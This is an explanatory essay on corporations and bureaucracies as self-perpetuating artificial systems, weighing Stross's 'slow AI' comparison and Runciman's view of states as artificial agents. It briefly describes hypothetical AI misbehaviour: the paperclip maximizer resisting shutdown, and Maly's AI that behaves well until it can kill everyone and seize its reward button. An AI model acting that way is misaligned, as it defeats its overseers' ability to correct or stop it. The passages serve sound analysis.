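# Corporations and bureaucracies as self-perpetuating artificial systems, and the "slow AI" comparison

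## What are corporations and bureaucracies, and in what senses can they keep themselves going?

A corporation is an organization that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who own it, run it or work for it. A bureaucracy is an organization that works through permanent offices, written rules and trained officials. Many organizations are both, but a plumber's registered one-woman company is only a corporation, and a tax office is a bureaucracy that is usually part of the state rather than a separate corporation.

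People deliberately set up corporations and bureaucracies and can close them, but both routinely replace their members, and some have outlived their founders by centuries. Because of this, some writers have described them as more than groups of people. Charles Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. How accurate this description is depends partly on what an organization has to do to count as keeping itself going, and corporate law is the easiest place to start.

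### What incorporation does

Incorporating a group creates a legal person, which is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, distinguishes natural persons, who have legal standing because they are human, from juridical persons, which have it because a legal system grants it. Companies are the most common juridical persons. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand are also juridical persons, so the status does not require a mind, goals, or even members.

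William Blackstone (1765), in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, explained the purpose of incorporation with the example of a college. Suppose a donor gives land to twenty scholars so that they can study and pray together. Without incorporation, someone has to transfer the land again every time a scholar dies and another joins. The scholars' house rules bind nobody, and it is unclear who may defend the group's privileges when an outsider attacks them. Incorporation removes these difficulties because the scholars and their successors now count as one person. The corporation stays the same person while its members change, which lawyers call perpetual succession. Blackstone called it "a person that never dies" and compared it to the Thames, which is still the same river though its water changes every instant.

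Blackstone listed five powers that come with incorporation. A corporation has perpetual succession, so it may elect new members to replace those who leave. It can sue, answer suits and otherwise act under its own name. It can also hold land, use a common seal and make by-laws. Even if every member signed a document, they did not bind the corporation without the seal, which turned their separate assents into a single act. A majority vote counted as the will of the whole. English law also applied incorporation to one person at a time. A parish parson was a "corporation sole", legally the same person as the parson of seven centuries earlier, so the churchyard and the tithes passed to the next parson rather than to the last one's children.

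"Never dies" means only that the death of a member does not end the corporation. Blackstone went on to list four things that do: an Act of Parliament, the death of all the members, a surrender of the charter to the king ("a kind of suicide"), and forfeiture of the charter for neglect or abuse. The second is less simple today, since some lawyers now ask whether a company could run with no people in it.

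A generation later Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law, combined the parts into one definition, which Stross quotes in full. Kyd wrote in 1793–94 that a corporation is many individuals united into one body, "having perpetual succession under an artificial form", with the legal capacity to act "in several respects, as an individual": to take and grant property, take on obligations, sue, and enjoy privileges in common. He added that the extent of these powers depends on the institution's design and on what the law grants it, at its creation or later.

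A corporation's charter is the founding document that sets out its purpose and powers, and its board is the small group that governs in its name. Both were at issue in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). The college's 1769 charter named trustees and let them choose their own successors. New Hampshire's legislature later raised the number of trustees to twenty-one, had the state's executive appoint the new ones, and set a board of overseers above them. Chief Justice Marshall held that the charter was a contract and that the state had broken it. In his reading, the donors had bargained for both a purpose and a way of keeping the college in the hands of people they approved of, "as far as human foresight can provide". Marshall also wrote the best-known American description of a corporation, "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". An ordinary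 business company renews its board through its owners, the shareholders, who elect it.

Until 1844 an English company needed a royal charter or its own Act of Parliament to incorporate, and only about a hundred companies did so between 1801 and 1844. The *Joint Stock Companies Act* (1844) opened a public register and gave the companies on it the "Qualities and Incidents of Corporations", but their shareholders remained answerable for the company's debts. Limited liability, under which shareholders can lose only what they have paid or promised for their shares, followed in 1855. The *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856* let any seven people with a lawful purpose form a company by signing a memorandum and registering it. The company consisted of the signers and whoever might "from Time to Time become Shareholders". Perpetual succession, which had required a charter or an Act, now came with registration.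 Limited liability made it easier to use, because people buying shares no longer had to worry about how rich the other shareholders were, and owners could be replaced almost as easily as clerks.

Lawyers have never agreed on what kind of thing a corporation is as a legal person. Chesterman sorts the theories into three families. Aggregate theories treat the corporation as shorthand for agreements among people. Fiction and concession theories treat it as a creation of the state. Realist theories hold that it acquires interests and an identity of its own. Anyone who calls a corporation an artificial agent, meaning a made thing that acts on the world in pursuit of goals, needs something close to a realist theory. Incorporation alone does not show that such a theory is true, and courts have mostly decided cases without choosing among the three.

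### Weber's account of bureaucracy

Legal personality explains how property and obligations can outlast people, but not how the work gets done after everyone experienced has left. The standard source on that question is *Bureaucracy*, by the German sociologist Max Weber (1921). Weber described an "ideal type", a deliberately pure model to compare with real administrations, and *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) ranks it among the most referenced concepts in the study of public administration since the Second World War.

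In Weber's model, the office exists apart from whoever holds it. Officials do not own their posts and cannot sell them or live off the fees. They draw a salary and later a pension, and they keep the office's money and equipment separate from their own. Each office has a fixed area of responsibility and a place in a hierarchy, in which higher offices supervise lower ones and hear appeals against them. Superiors appoint officials for their training and qualifications, often after an examination. Officials conduct business through written files and apply general rules. These features make officials replaceable, because a successor can read the files, learn the rules and carry on. Weber saw no difference in principle here between the state and business, and he called the largest capitalist firms "unequalled models of strict bureaucratic organization".

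Weber wrote that a fully established bureaucracy is "among those social structures which are the hardest to destroy" (translated by Guenther Roth and Claus Wittich, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*). He argued that officials depend on the bureaucracy for their living and share an interest in keeping it going. He also argued that the public cannot do without their expertise, and that chaos follows if their work stops. Everyone involved is also in the habit of obeying, so he thought the followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin were naive to suppose that burning the files would destroy it.

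In Weber's account, a bureaucracy can outlast the people who control it. He observed that an invading army need only replace the top officials and the rest will keep working. Bismarck had spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, but when he resigned, he was surprised to find that they carried on as if one part of a machine had been replaced. The impersonality that makes a bureaucracy durable also lets anyone who gains control of it use it. Weber also warned that a bureaucracy isn't necessarily powerful just because it is indispensable, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies but did not rule them.

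Weber made permanent bureaucracy conditional on a steady income, from profits in a firm or taxes in a state, and the Roman Empire disintegrated while its administration was becoming more bureaucratic. He argued from mechanism and historical example and did not count how many bureaucracies had ended. In the English text of Weber that many students read, an office tends to continue after "having fulfilled its task", but this stronger claim probably comes from the translator. In the Roth and Wittich version, the same sentence means only that once an office exists, someone will always fill it. That reading fits the surrounding argument better, which is about why a higher office may not simply take over the work of a lower one. Offices may well outlive their tasks, but the claim needs better support than that sentence.

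### One company over fifty years

Suppose two sisters in Leeds register a company, Aldous Lamps, in 1976 to make paraffin lamps. They own all the shares and employ nine people. Demand for paraffin lamps falls, and by 1985 the company makes bicycle lights. One sister sells her shares to a local investor, and the other leaves hers to a nephew, who sells them to a pension fund. The company moves to Bradford, changes its name and switches from bicycle lights to street lighting. The last of the original nine employees retires in 2014. By 2026 the company has no factory and writes software that controls street lamps. None of its 1976 employees, owners, products or buildings remain.

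In law, Aldous Lamps is still the same company. It has the same entry on the register, and it kept the rights and obligations attached to that entry. If it signed a ninety-nine-year lease in 1977, it is still the tenant. If it promised pensions to the lamp makers, it still owes them. Nobody ever had to transfer the lease or the pension obligations to a new owner.

A second answer, closer to Weber's, is that a chain of overlapping posts, files and habits continued. The staff were never all new at once. Each bookkeeper showed the next one the ledgers, and a rule about customers who pay late, which somebody wrote in 1979 after a bad winter, still applies though nobody remembers the winter.

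These two answers can conflict. In 1998 the company could have sold its workshop, order book, files and brand to a rival, with all the staff moving across, and the remaining shell could have used the money to let out flats. Legally, the shell would still be the original company, but the staff and customers would say that the lamp company had a new owner. Anyone calculating how long firms survive has to decide whether to count the legal entity or the business.

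Blackstone's comparison to a river fits Aldous Lamps less well than it fits the college. The Thames keeps its course while its water changes, but Aldous Lamps changed its business too. Almost the only constant was that, on average over the years, it had to bring in at least as much money as it spent. The company needed to do this to survive, but whether it was ever anyone's purpose is a separate question.

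### Three senses of self-perpetuation

"Aldous Lamps kept itself going for fifty years" can mean three quite different things.

1. It lasted. This is a fact about dates, and it would be as true of a garden wall.
2. Its own working kept it up. Sales paid wages, wages bought work, and the work produced more lamps to sell. When people left, those who remained hired and trained others. None of this requires that anyone aim at the company's survival.
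3. It acted in order to last. In 1985 the board saw the orders falling and switched to bicycle lights because the company would otherwise have closed.

Perpetual succession guarantees none of these, because it only prevents a company from ending when its members die. A company that has it can still go bankrupt in its first year.

The claim that an organization acts in order to last is by far the hardest to establish. We would need to know whether it would have acted differently without a threat, and then whose aim explains what it did. The directors of 1985 may have wanted to keep their salaries, and the sisters their dividends. If private motives like these account for every step, the company survived through people's efforts without having an aim of its own. Weber is unclear on this point. He attributes the shared interest in perpetuating the apparatus to the officials, but in the same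 chapter he writes of the "sure instincts of the bureaucracy" for maintaining its own power, as though the bureaucracy itself had them.

### Four separate claims

People who describe corporations as runaway machines usually combine four claims: that organizations persist, that they are agents, that they drift from human purposes, and that they are superintelligent. Any one of these could be true of an organization while the others are false.

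The office of parson, a corporation sole, is a legal means of holding a churchyard. It can last for seven hundred years without having a goal. An election campaign, by contrast, looks much like an agent because it has a goal and changes its tactics when the polls move, but it shuts down on schedule after the vote.

A corporation can also drift from its purpose without being an agent itself. Blackstone assumed that corporations would "deviate from the end of their institution", and blamed the ordinary frailty of the individuals in them. The law's remedy was a visitor, an outsider with authority to inspect the corporation and correct it. Departing from a founder's purpose is different from departing from what is good for people, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Aldous Lamps abandoned its founders' product without hurting anyone, while a company that stuck to its founders' plan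 could do harm for decades.

Superintelligence is the most demanding of the four. Chesterman uses the word for entities that surpass human cognition in every domain. A large firm can design an airliner, which no single person could do, by dividing the work among many people. That does not show that the firm out-thinks the best human at each part of the work, let alone at everything else.

### Terms from AI

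The comparison with AI uses two technical terms. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses those steps itself. Today it is usually built around a language model. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it, and also the research field that tries to secure that match.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any further aim. Money and survival are the usual examples. Stross treats revenue as an instrumental goal for companies, because a firm that runs out of money will fail at its purpose, whether that is brewing beer or selling life insurance.

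The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. It supposes a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Stross's retelling, the machine can improve itself but cannot change its goal, so it eventually tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips. It does this without malice toward the humans who designed it, however bad the result is for them. It would also try to stop anyone from switching it off, but only because it can't make paperclips while it is off. It would therefore act to preserve itself without valuing its own existence.

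## What does Charles Stross mean by calling corporations slow AIs?

Charles Stross, a British science fiction novelist, thinks that something like the paperclip maximizer has existed for centuries. He calls corporations "slow AIs" because he sees them as artificial systems that pursue goals at the speed of human office work. His 2017 talk in Leipzig is much more about companies, regulators and advertising than about machine intelligence.

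### The argument of the talk

Stross told the congress that the development of artificial intelligence happened "no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844". Britain opened its company register in 1844. He did not explain the earlier date, but he was probably referring to the English trading venture that became the Muscovy Company, an early joint-stock company whose first ships sailed in 1553.

Stross began from the fact that corporations are artificial but are legally persons. He also took it as obvious that they have goals and pursue them, although philosophers dispute this.

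Next he turned to the people inside. A company keeps employees only while they can do their jobs, and it can put someone else in the same place, much as a body replaces its cells. Even chief executives are replaceable. They can bend a company to their personal wishes for a while, but it can get rid of them if they damage it. His example was Harvey Weinstein, whose film company had dismissed him two months earlier. (The dismissal did not save the company, which filed for bankruptcy the following March.)

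When Elon Musk was warning the public about paperclip maximizers, Stross replied that three of Musk's own companies already fit the description. Tesla maximizes batteries, since an electric car is "a battery with wheels and seats". SpaceX maximizes the payload it puts into orbit, and SolarCity maximized solar panels. He said all three share an underlying design that maximizes the return on shareholders' investment. He extended this to every company, since any that fails to make money goes bankrupt or is acquired by a larger one. Revenue is the instrumental goal they all share, and it corresponds to the paperclips.

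Companies mostly earn their revenue by doing what they say they do. Sometimes, though, they try to shape the law so that money will flow to them regardless, by paying lobbyists to get favourable rules and paying bribes when they can get away with it. Stross's long example in the talk is the car. Mass motoring needs filling stations and pipelines, and these need access to land with oil under it, which he connected to the occupation of Iraq. Mass motoring also brings jaywalking laws and encourages sprawling suburbs, which buses and trams serve badly. He granted that the car industry alone isn't a pure paperclip maximizer. Together with oil, road building and accident insurance, however, it forms a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem", which kills about one and a quarter million people a year on the roads as a side effect of selling cars.

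One of Stross's examples fits his theory poorly. Ernest Marples, Britain's transport minister in the early 1960s, oversaw cuts to railway branch lines during a surge in road building, and made a fortune from shares in a motorway construction company. His own greed explains his conduct, without assuming that the company had a goal of its own.

Governments restrain companies mainly by regulating them, and Stross gave regulation credit for safer cars. In the 1950s seat belts were not standard, and cars of the 1970s had no crumple zones. He then described two ways in which regulation fails:

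- **Capture.** An industry gains control of its own regulator. An agency that oversees a complicated technology needs staff who understand it, and most of those people come from the industry. Ajit Pai, the head of the US Federal Communications Commission, had just voted to end net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Pai had once been a lawyer for Verizon, one of the companies the commission regulates.
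- **Lag.** The technology changes faster than the rules. A European Union directive made websites warn visitors about cookies, the small files that help sites track them, but the warnings only appeared in 2011, when sites already had other ways of tracking people. Uber had been in business for eight years, subsidizing its drivers to push out competitors, before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

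### What the talk was for

Stross was trying to explain the present with this comparison, rather than warn about future machines. He interpreted the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump largely as protests against political systems that companies had shaped to suit themselves. He called the text polemical and said he had no solution to the regulatory problems it described.

He also dismissed the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will soon change the world beyond recognition. He saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming, or that anyone wanted it apart from a few people in cognitive science departments. He instead expected self-optimizing tools that nobody understands and that are no more like a human mind than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull.

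The forecast about self-directed AI was wrong. AI agents now take a goal and choose their own steps toward it, and some of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build AI as good as people at everything. oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026) collects accounts of engineers directing fleets of software-writing agents. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

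The same page quotes a post of August 2026 in which Stross calls language models "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment" and sees no reason to think them sentient. This is consistent with the talk, because he never said that a slow AI had a mind. In the post he explains that humans evolved a tendency to see intentions behind events, so we assume that a mind produced any text we read. His warning about chatbots applies equally when we hear that an oil company "wants" a tax cut.

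Near the end of the argument, Stross conceded that real companies have several agendas at once. They pursue their stated goal, seek profit, expand into new areas, and accommodate "whoever is currently in the driver's seat". This concession is bigger than he made it sound, because a company with four goals has to trade them off against each other rather than sacrifice everything to one, as a single-goal machine would. We can't predict those trade-offs from the company's need for revenue.

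By 2023 Stross was putting much more weight on the people who run corporations. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, he blames the state of the century on rich men who read cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". One of the people he names is Mark Zuckerberg, who has enough votes at Meta that the other shareholders cannot remove him, so at Meta, at least, the chief executive is not a replaceable part of the company.

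### Earlier and parallel versions

The comparison is much older than the talk. In *Cybernetics and Society*, published in 1950 and soon revised, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described government bureaus, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that if an organization uses people as cogs, it matters little that they are alive. Such an organization, like a literal machine, may carry out an instruction in a way that nobody wanted. He compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener thought that the governing machines others had imagined were much too crude to take control of humanity. He was more afraid that some people would use such machines, or equally mechanical political techniques, to control the rest.

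In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi claimed that the singularity had already happened. In his account, it was the industrial revolution, which was over by the end of 1918 and created inhuman information-processing systems in the form of markets and modern bureaucracies, public or private. A market has no charter or directors, so Shalizi's version does not depend on legal personality. Shalizi was also more careful than Stross about goals. He wrote that these systems have a "drive" to expand, but rejected "agenda" and "purpose" as too human for systems that constantly calculate but are not intelligent in the way we are.

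Twelve days later Stross published his own first version, a blog post called "Invaders from Mars", which surro-fil's *Corperate Sociopathy and Utopia* (2010) reprinted. The post made much of the 2017 argument, but with aliens in place of AI. Stross described corporations as "hive organisms" that pursue growth and profitability and avoid pain, which for them means lawsuits, prosecution or a fall in shareholder value. He called the hypothesis "admittedly whimsical".

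Two replies to that post also apply to the talk. In *Marx’s Theory of Alien Nation*, Peter Frase (2010) wrote that the argument was really about capitalism rather than the corporation. In Marx's account, the drive to turn money into more money governs both capitalists and workers. If so, abolishing corporate personhood would not solve the problem. Frase also remarked that a robot takeover would be a better science fiction comparison, since people made these aliens. Stross used such a comparison seven years later. A commenter at Futurismic (2010) objected that describing corporations as having a "will" distracts from the rich people who use them as tools.

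Other writers developed the idea in the years between. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers turned it into an academic paper, and Gizmodo's *Collectively intelligent artificial creatures are already among us, argues scientist* quotes its claim that corporations already "participate as intelligent agents in our society". In a Quiet Babylon post, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, Tim Maly tried to account for the good that companies do. Maly imagined an AI whose goal is to get a button pressed. People press it whenever the AI gives a right answer, so the AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed automatically. Maly suggested that profit might have worked the same way. For a long time the best way to make it may have been to invent things that improved people's lives, until companies became powerful enough to reshape the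 world to suit themselves. This would explain why the pursuit of profit could look benign for a century and then stop looking that way. Maly did not say when the change came or how anyone could detect it, and admitted that the idea needed "about a million caveats".

Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) was published a few days before the talk. Chiang, another science fiction writer, wondered why technologists took stories like the paperclip maximizer seriously, and concluded that they recognized their own companies in them. In the extracts quoted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), he adds a qualification that Stross does not make, which is that corporations "don't operate autonomously". The people who run them can presumably step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, but capitalism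 does not reward them for it. On this account, a company can be single-minded without a will of its own, because of the incentives acting on its people. A comment under the text of the talk, evidently by Stross, says that he came across Chiang's essay when he was halfway through writing.

The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) argued in *Emergences* that corporations and nation states have developed goals that don't quite match those of their founders, owners, employees or customers, and that none of these people can control them. He based the claim about control on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. As he explained it, to control something you need as many possible states as it has, and no individual has as many as Google.

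Hillis's version of the law requires more control than most people need. Someone who cares about one outcome only has to be able to counter whatever would disturb it, and can ignore everything else the system does. Shareholders, for example, can vote to sell a company without knowing what is in its emails. Hillis made a better point about software, which is that an employee could once ignore a senseless or unkind company policy, but increasingly the policy is built into the computer system and the employee can't override it.

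The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that people became healthier and safer, on average, after these large organizations appeared, so their goals don't necessarily conflict with ours. Hillis answered that this depends on the balance of power, which he thought was shifting toward corporations.

### From needing money to maximizing it

Nearly everything in Stross's comparison depends on one inference, which goes roughly like this:

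1. A company that does not make enough money will go bankrupt or be swallowed by another.
2. So every company, whatever its stated goal, also has the goal of making money.
3. So every company is a money maximizer, in the way that the imaginary AI is a paperclip maximizer.

The first step is roughly true, although investors can keep a loss-making company alive for years. The second is fair if "goal" means something the people in charge cannot neglect. The third doesn't follow. Stross himself compares making money to breathing, and mammals die if they stop breathing but don't try to breathe as much as possible.

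To survive, a company only has to meet a minimum. It can usually carry on as long as its cash at the start of the year, plus its revenue and any new money from lenders or investors, stays above what it spends. In 1990 Aldous Lamps, the invented company from Leeds, spent £600,000 and took in £630,000. Its directors then refused an exporter's order that would have doubled sales at a good margin, because they did not want to run a night shift. A revenue maximizer would have accepted. The directors also paid out the £30,000 surplus as a dividend, when a company bent on survival would have saved it for a bad year. Aldous Lamps was still in business in 1991, although it had maximized neither revenue nor its chance of survival.

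Stross also uses revenue, profit and return to shareholders interchangeably, but no company could maximize all of them at once. Uber's subsidies increased both its revenue and its losses. A board that sells its company to a competitor for a high price may do very well for the shareholders but end the company.

The imaginary AI seeks unlimited resources because its final goal, making paperclips, has no limit. A village bakery whose owners want a decent living from it needs only a limited amount of money. Some companies do have an unlimited need for revenue, but only because something else makes their aims unlimited.

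One such pressure comes from investors. An interviewee in Salon (2026) points out that a share is a claim on future earnings, so its price falls steeply when a company stops growing. Suppose a company pays its owners £1 million a year and investors want a 10% return. By a standard formula, the company is worth £10 million if they expect the payments to stay flat. If they expect the payments to grow by 7% a year for ever, it is worth £1 million divided by 0.03 (the 10% minus the 7%), or about £33 million. News that growth has ended would wipe out 70% of that value, even if the company kept all its customers. Executives who own shares have a strong reason to prevent that, and a lower share price also makes the company easier for a competitor to buy. But the pressure is strongest where investors have already paid for growth, and it doesn't apply to the bakery.

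Competition can have a similar effect. If competitors cut their prices until nobody has any slack, a company may have to earn all it can just to break even. A company's goals can also depend on its size. In the discussion with Hillis, the political scientist Robert Axelrod said that a small restaurant has two goals, to make money for its owners and to survive. A huge chain can also try to control its environment, including the regulations that apply to it. So we should expect large firms to lobby as they do in Stross's examples, but we can infer little from this about companies in general.

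A weaker claim still holds. Every company needs money, and when it is close to running out, getting more usually takes priority over its stated purpose. This is enough to explain why an industry fights hardest against the rules that threaten its income, but it doesn't imply that the industry maximizes anything.

### Do companies respond to feedback in a way that the paperclip maximizer doesn't?

In a January 2018 discussion of the talk on the forum MetaFilter, a user called "allegedly" doubted Stross's analogy for a different reason. Companies have to adapt to customers, competitors and governments, whereas the paperclip maximizer consumes the universe because its arbitrary goal has no connection to external feedback.

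A paperclip maximizer would need plenty of feedback about where to find metal and which factories work, but it would ignore feedback about whether it should make paperclips at all. Companies do get some feedback of that second kind. Customers can stop buying a product, and governments can ban it, as they did with leaded petrol.

Stross's likely answer is in the talk, where he agreed that we have ways of keeping companies in check but said that these work badly against "AIs that deploy the dark arts", by which he meant corruption and bribery. A company can respond to a new safety rule by making a safer car or by getting the rule repealed. If it can get the rule repealed cheaply, the feedback no longer protects anyone. Maly's button has the same weakness, since the button guides the AI only until the AI gets control of it.

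That is a good answer where capture succeeds, but he gave only a few cases and didn't estimate how often it does. In his own history of the car, regulators won on seat belts, indicators and crumple zones against one of the most powerful industries of the century. The answer also works better for law than for customers, because an industry may capture its regulator and still lose its buyers, as the makers of paraffin lamps did.

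Another MetaFilter reader, "chortly", thought the language of AI made companies seem more mysterious than they are. People have feared giant artificial persons since Hobbes's *Leviathan*, and companies do their damage by familiar methods such as bribery and cheating. Stross's evidence supports this, because a journalist could have reported on the lobbyists, the minister's shares and the regulator's former employer without mentioning AI. A third reader replied that Stross wanted these systems regulated, which suggests he doesn't think they are unstoppable.

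## Why does David Runciman call states and corporations artificial agents?

Stross's slow AIs are companies, and governments appear in his talk mainly as regulators that companies have captured or outpaced. In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023), a professor of politics at Cambridge, puts states in the same category as companies. He argues that people have been building superhuman machines, in the form of states and corporations, for several centuries, and that these machines will largely decide what happens with AI. He had presented the idea to AI researchers in *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), the same year as Stross's talk, and he repeated it at the Hay Festival in *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs* (2024). The historian Jill Lepore has since published a related book that, according to *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial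 Intelligence* (Finn, 2026), treats AI as the latest in a long line of systems for automating and structuring social life.

### Hobbes's artificial man

Runciman starts from *Leviathan*, which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published in 1651. Hobbes opens by suggesting that automata, engines that move themselves "by springs and wheeles as doth a watch", have an artificial life. He writes that the heart is only a spring and the joints are only wheels. If people can make an artificial animal, he argues, they can also make an artificial man. This artificial man is the state, which is bigger and stronger than a natural man and exists to protect him. The book's frontispiece shows a giant whose body is made up of many small people.

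Writing in the aftermath of the English Civil War, Hobbes had a low opinion of people in groups. In Runciman's summary, he thought that crowds riot and parliaments encourage posturing, so he preferred a monarch. He accepted the risk that royal inbreeding would produce a fool, because he thought even a fool was better than an endless violent argument about who should rule. The state therefore had to be a mechanism that would work whoever was in charge, even someone incompetent. In the offices Weber later described, one official could also replace another, but both were trained.

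### An agent that need not be intelligent

In Runciman's account, groups can have a collective body, a collective mind, or both. He illustrates this with a management training exercise in which the carpet of a conference room stands for a poisonous river and a few sheets of paper stand for islands. The gaps between the islands are too wide for anyone to cross alone, so the members have to form a kind of bridge to get everybody over. They also have to settle on a plan before time runs out, whether by following a leader or by voting.

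The trainees need both strength and planning, but one often exists without the other. The migrant labourers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar supplied the strength and had little say in anything, while the architects could make all their decisions without lifting a beam. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing it.

Runciman considers what kind of machine Hobbes's state is. It isn't really a robot, because a robot is a physical object and the state is not. It might be an algorithm, a procedure that produces a result. The historian George Dyson went further and suggested that Hobbes had imagined a distributed artificial brain. Runciman likes this idea but rejects it, because Hobbes never credits the state with an intelligence of its own. Hobbes's state moves without thinking, as a watch does, and "is no smarter than the rest of us".

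Runciman calls the state an artificial agent because of its reach, which he terms "superagency". A minister who closes a border may be no cleverer than the travellers stuck there, but thousands of officials act on the minister's decision.

Runciman hasn't always kept to the distinction. His book contradicts the title of *Superintelligence Already Rules the World* (2020), a podcast in which he explained the idea to Azeem Azhar. In a public conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), he called the state a robot without much qualification. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, Smith, a sympathetic reviewer, unsurprisingly took him to be describing two "artificial intelligences".

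Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, does call corporations intelligent, because they solve problems and decide how best to achieve their goals. He took this standard from a leading AI textbook. Most states would meet it too, so he and Runciman disagree mainly about what "intelligent" means. Runciman denies that the state is cleverer than its members, while Kuipers only requires that an organization choose how to pursue its goals. Neither point settles whether those goals belong to the organization or to the people in it, a question that philosophical theories of group minds address.

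Some reviewers complained that Runciman never defines his terms. Merion West's review, *The Handover*, makes this complaint about "robot" and "state". Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman’s armchair politics*, objects to "artificial", which he thinks Runciman uses as if it meant "collective". But Eagleton also quotes Runciman as saying that crowds, which are collective, "form and disperse naturally", like rainstorms. So Runciman must mean something narrower by "artificial", probably that people deliberately organized the group and gave it a way of making decisions.

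Hobbes may not have meant that the state itself acts. According to *The two faces of personhood*, an article in the *European Journal of Political Theory*, he used "person" both for a representative and for whoever the representative stands for. An estate agent is a person in the first sense and the agent's client in the second. On this reading, Hobbes's state is like the client, a character in whose name others act. Hobbes did allow for characters that cannot act, since he says in *Leviathan* that an overseer can "personate" a bridge.

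Runciman's account of the word "person" also begins with a character, because the word comes from the classical term for a mask. He thinks, though, that the mask and its wearer together make a creature that we can't reduce to either. Official roles give this view some support, since a judge may pass a sentence she thinks is wrong because the law requires it, and her own wishes don't explain that decision. But we can explain it by her role without adding another agent that wanted the sentence.

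### Do modern institutions work regardless of their people?

For Runciman, modern states and corporations are special because people can replicate them. Durability doesn't set them apart, since the Roman Republic and Empire lasted longer than any state that exists today, and the Catholic Church is about two thousand years old. He argues that it used to be very hard to transplant a form of political or economic life from one place to another, but that there is now a blueprint that works in very different conditions. His example is Denmark and South Korea, which are both prosperous and have little else in common. He concludes that these organizations "can work regardless of the people and places they have to work with".

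This is plausible for companies, because the law supplies the blueprint and the founders only have to register, but nobody can create a state that way. Eagleton points out that feudalism also spread across much of the world, and that we can't understand today's Britain and Bolivia as copies of one design without studying the colonialism, conflict and revolutions that formed them. The Church is also a problem for the argument, since it has set up similar dioceses on every inhabited continent. Runciman could reply that dioceses are branches of one institution, while Denmark and South Korea are independent of each other. That difference is real, but being independent doesn't make a state more like a machine than a diocese is.

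"Regardless of the people" can't be literally true, and Runciman doesn't quite believe it. He accepts that a state can break down like any machine, and that copying one is harder than it looks. According to publicity for his talks, such as Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Handing Over Control with David Runciman*, states and corporations "need never die", but in the book he writes that they all must die.

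The term "artificial agent" leaves out how much a state depends on the people in it. A state can do without almost any one of them, but only while enough of the others keep doing their jobs and expect everyone else to do the same. For almost twenty years after 2001, foreign governments helped build a modern Afghan state, with a constitution, ministries and a national army. In August 2021 it collapsed within ten days of losing its first provincial capital, because soldiers and officials stopped doing their jobs, even though the state's formal design had not changed.

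A firm can also fail while everyone in it follows the rules. If the directors of Aldous Lamps had insisted on paraffin lamps in 1985, the company would have closed with its posts and ledgers in order.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Runciman told Lewis that this showed how much corporate structure matters. Altman might be the smartest man in the world, he said, but his opponents had a majority on the board. By the middle of the following week nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman was returning, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were losing their seats. This undercut Runciman's example, because the formal rules had worked as written and people in the company still overrode them.

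Runciman's fear of Donald Trump is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a state works regardless of who runs it. He told Lewis that Trump was dangerous because he was "hyperpersonalizing the impersonal machine", which would be impossible if the machine worked the same way under any operator. Impersonality makes more sense as a quality that institutions achieve to a degree and can lose. Runciman describes technology companies this way, saying that their rule-breaking founders usually give way to duller managers, as Steve Jobs did to Tim Cook, but he accepted that Elon Musk might keep running his companies as a "personal fiefdom".

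### Does the First Singularity explain growth?

After millennia of near stagnation, economic growth accelerated sharply in the past two centuries, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this transformation "the First Singularity". The Second Singularity would come if AI changed human life as thoroughly. He connects the two by arguing that states and corporations changed us so much that we became able to build thinking machines.

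Runciman claims only that modern states and corporations "facilitated" the change, and he acknowledges that people already have many explanations for it, including the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck. Even this limited claim fits the dates poorly. He traces the modern state to the seventeenth century, long before growth took off, but British companies could not incorporate by simple registration until 1844, when the country was already industrializing. Corporations may have helped growth continue and spread, but they probably didn't start it in Britain.

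Denmark and South Korea are weak evidence that the blueprint makes countries rich, since both are successes. We would also have to count the countries that adopted it and stayed poor. Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, called the passage about the two countries "startlingly stupid" without giving this or any other reason.

*Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, a review in the *New Yorker*, describes a more informative claim that Runciman makes later in the book. He borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Inside the corridor, the state and independent corporations keep each other in check. If the state is too strong, it becomes exploitative and corrupt, and if corporations are too strong, the people making money also make the rules. On this view, a modern state without independent companies should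 do badly, and North Korea has done much worse than South Korea. But this comparison tests the claim only if we can measure the balance of power without first looking at how rich a country became.

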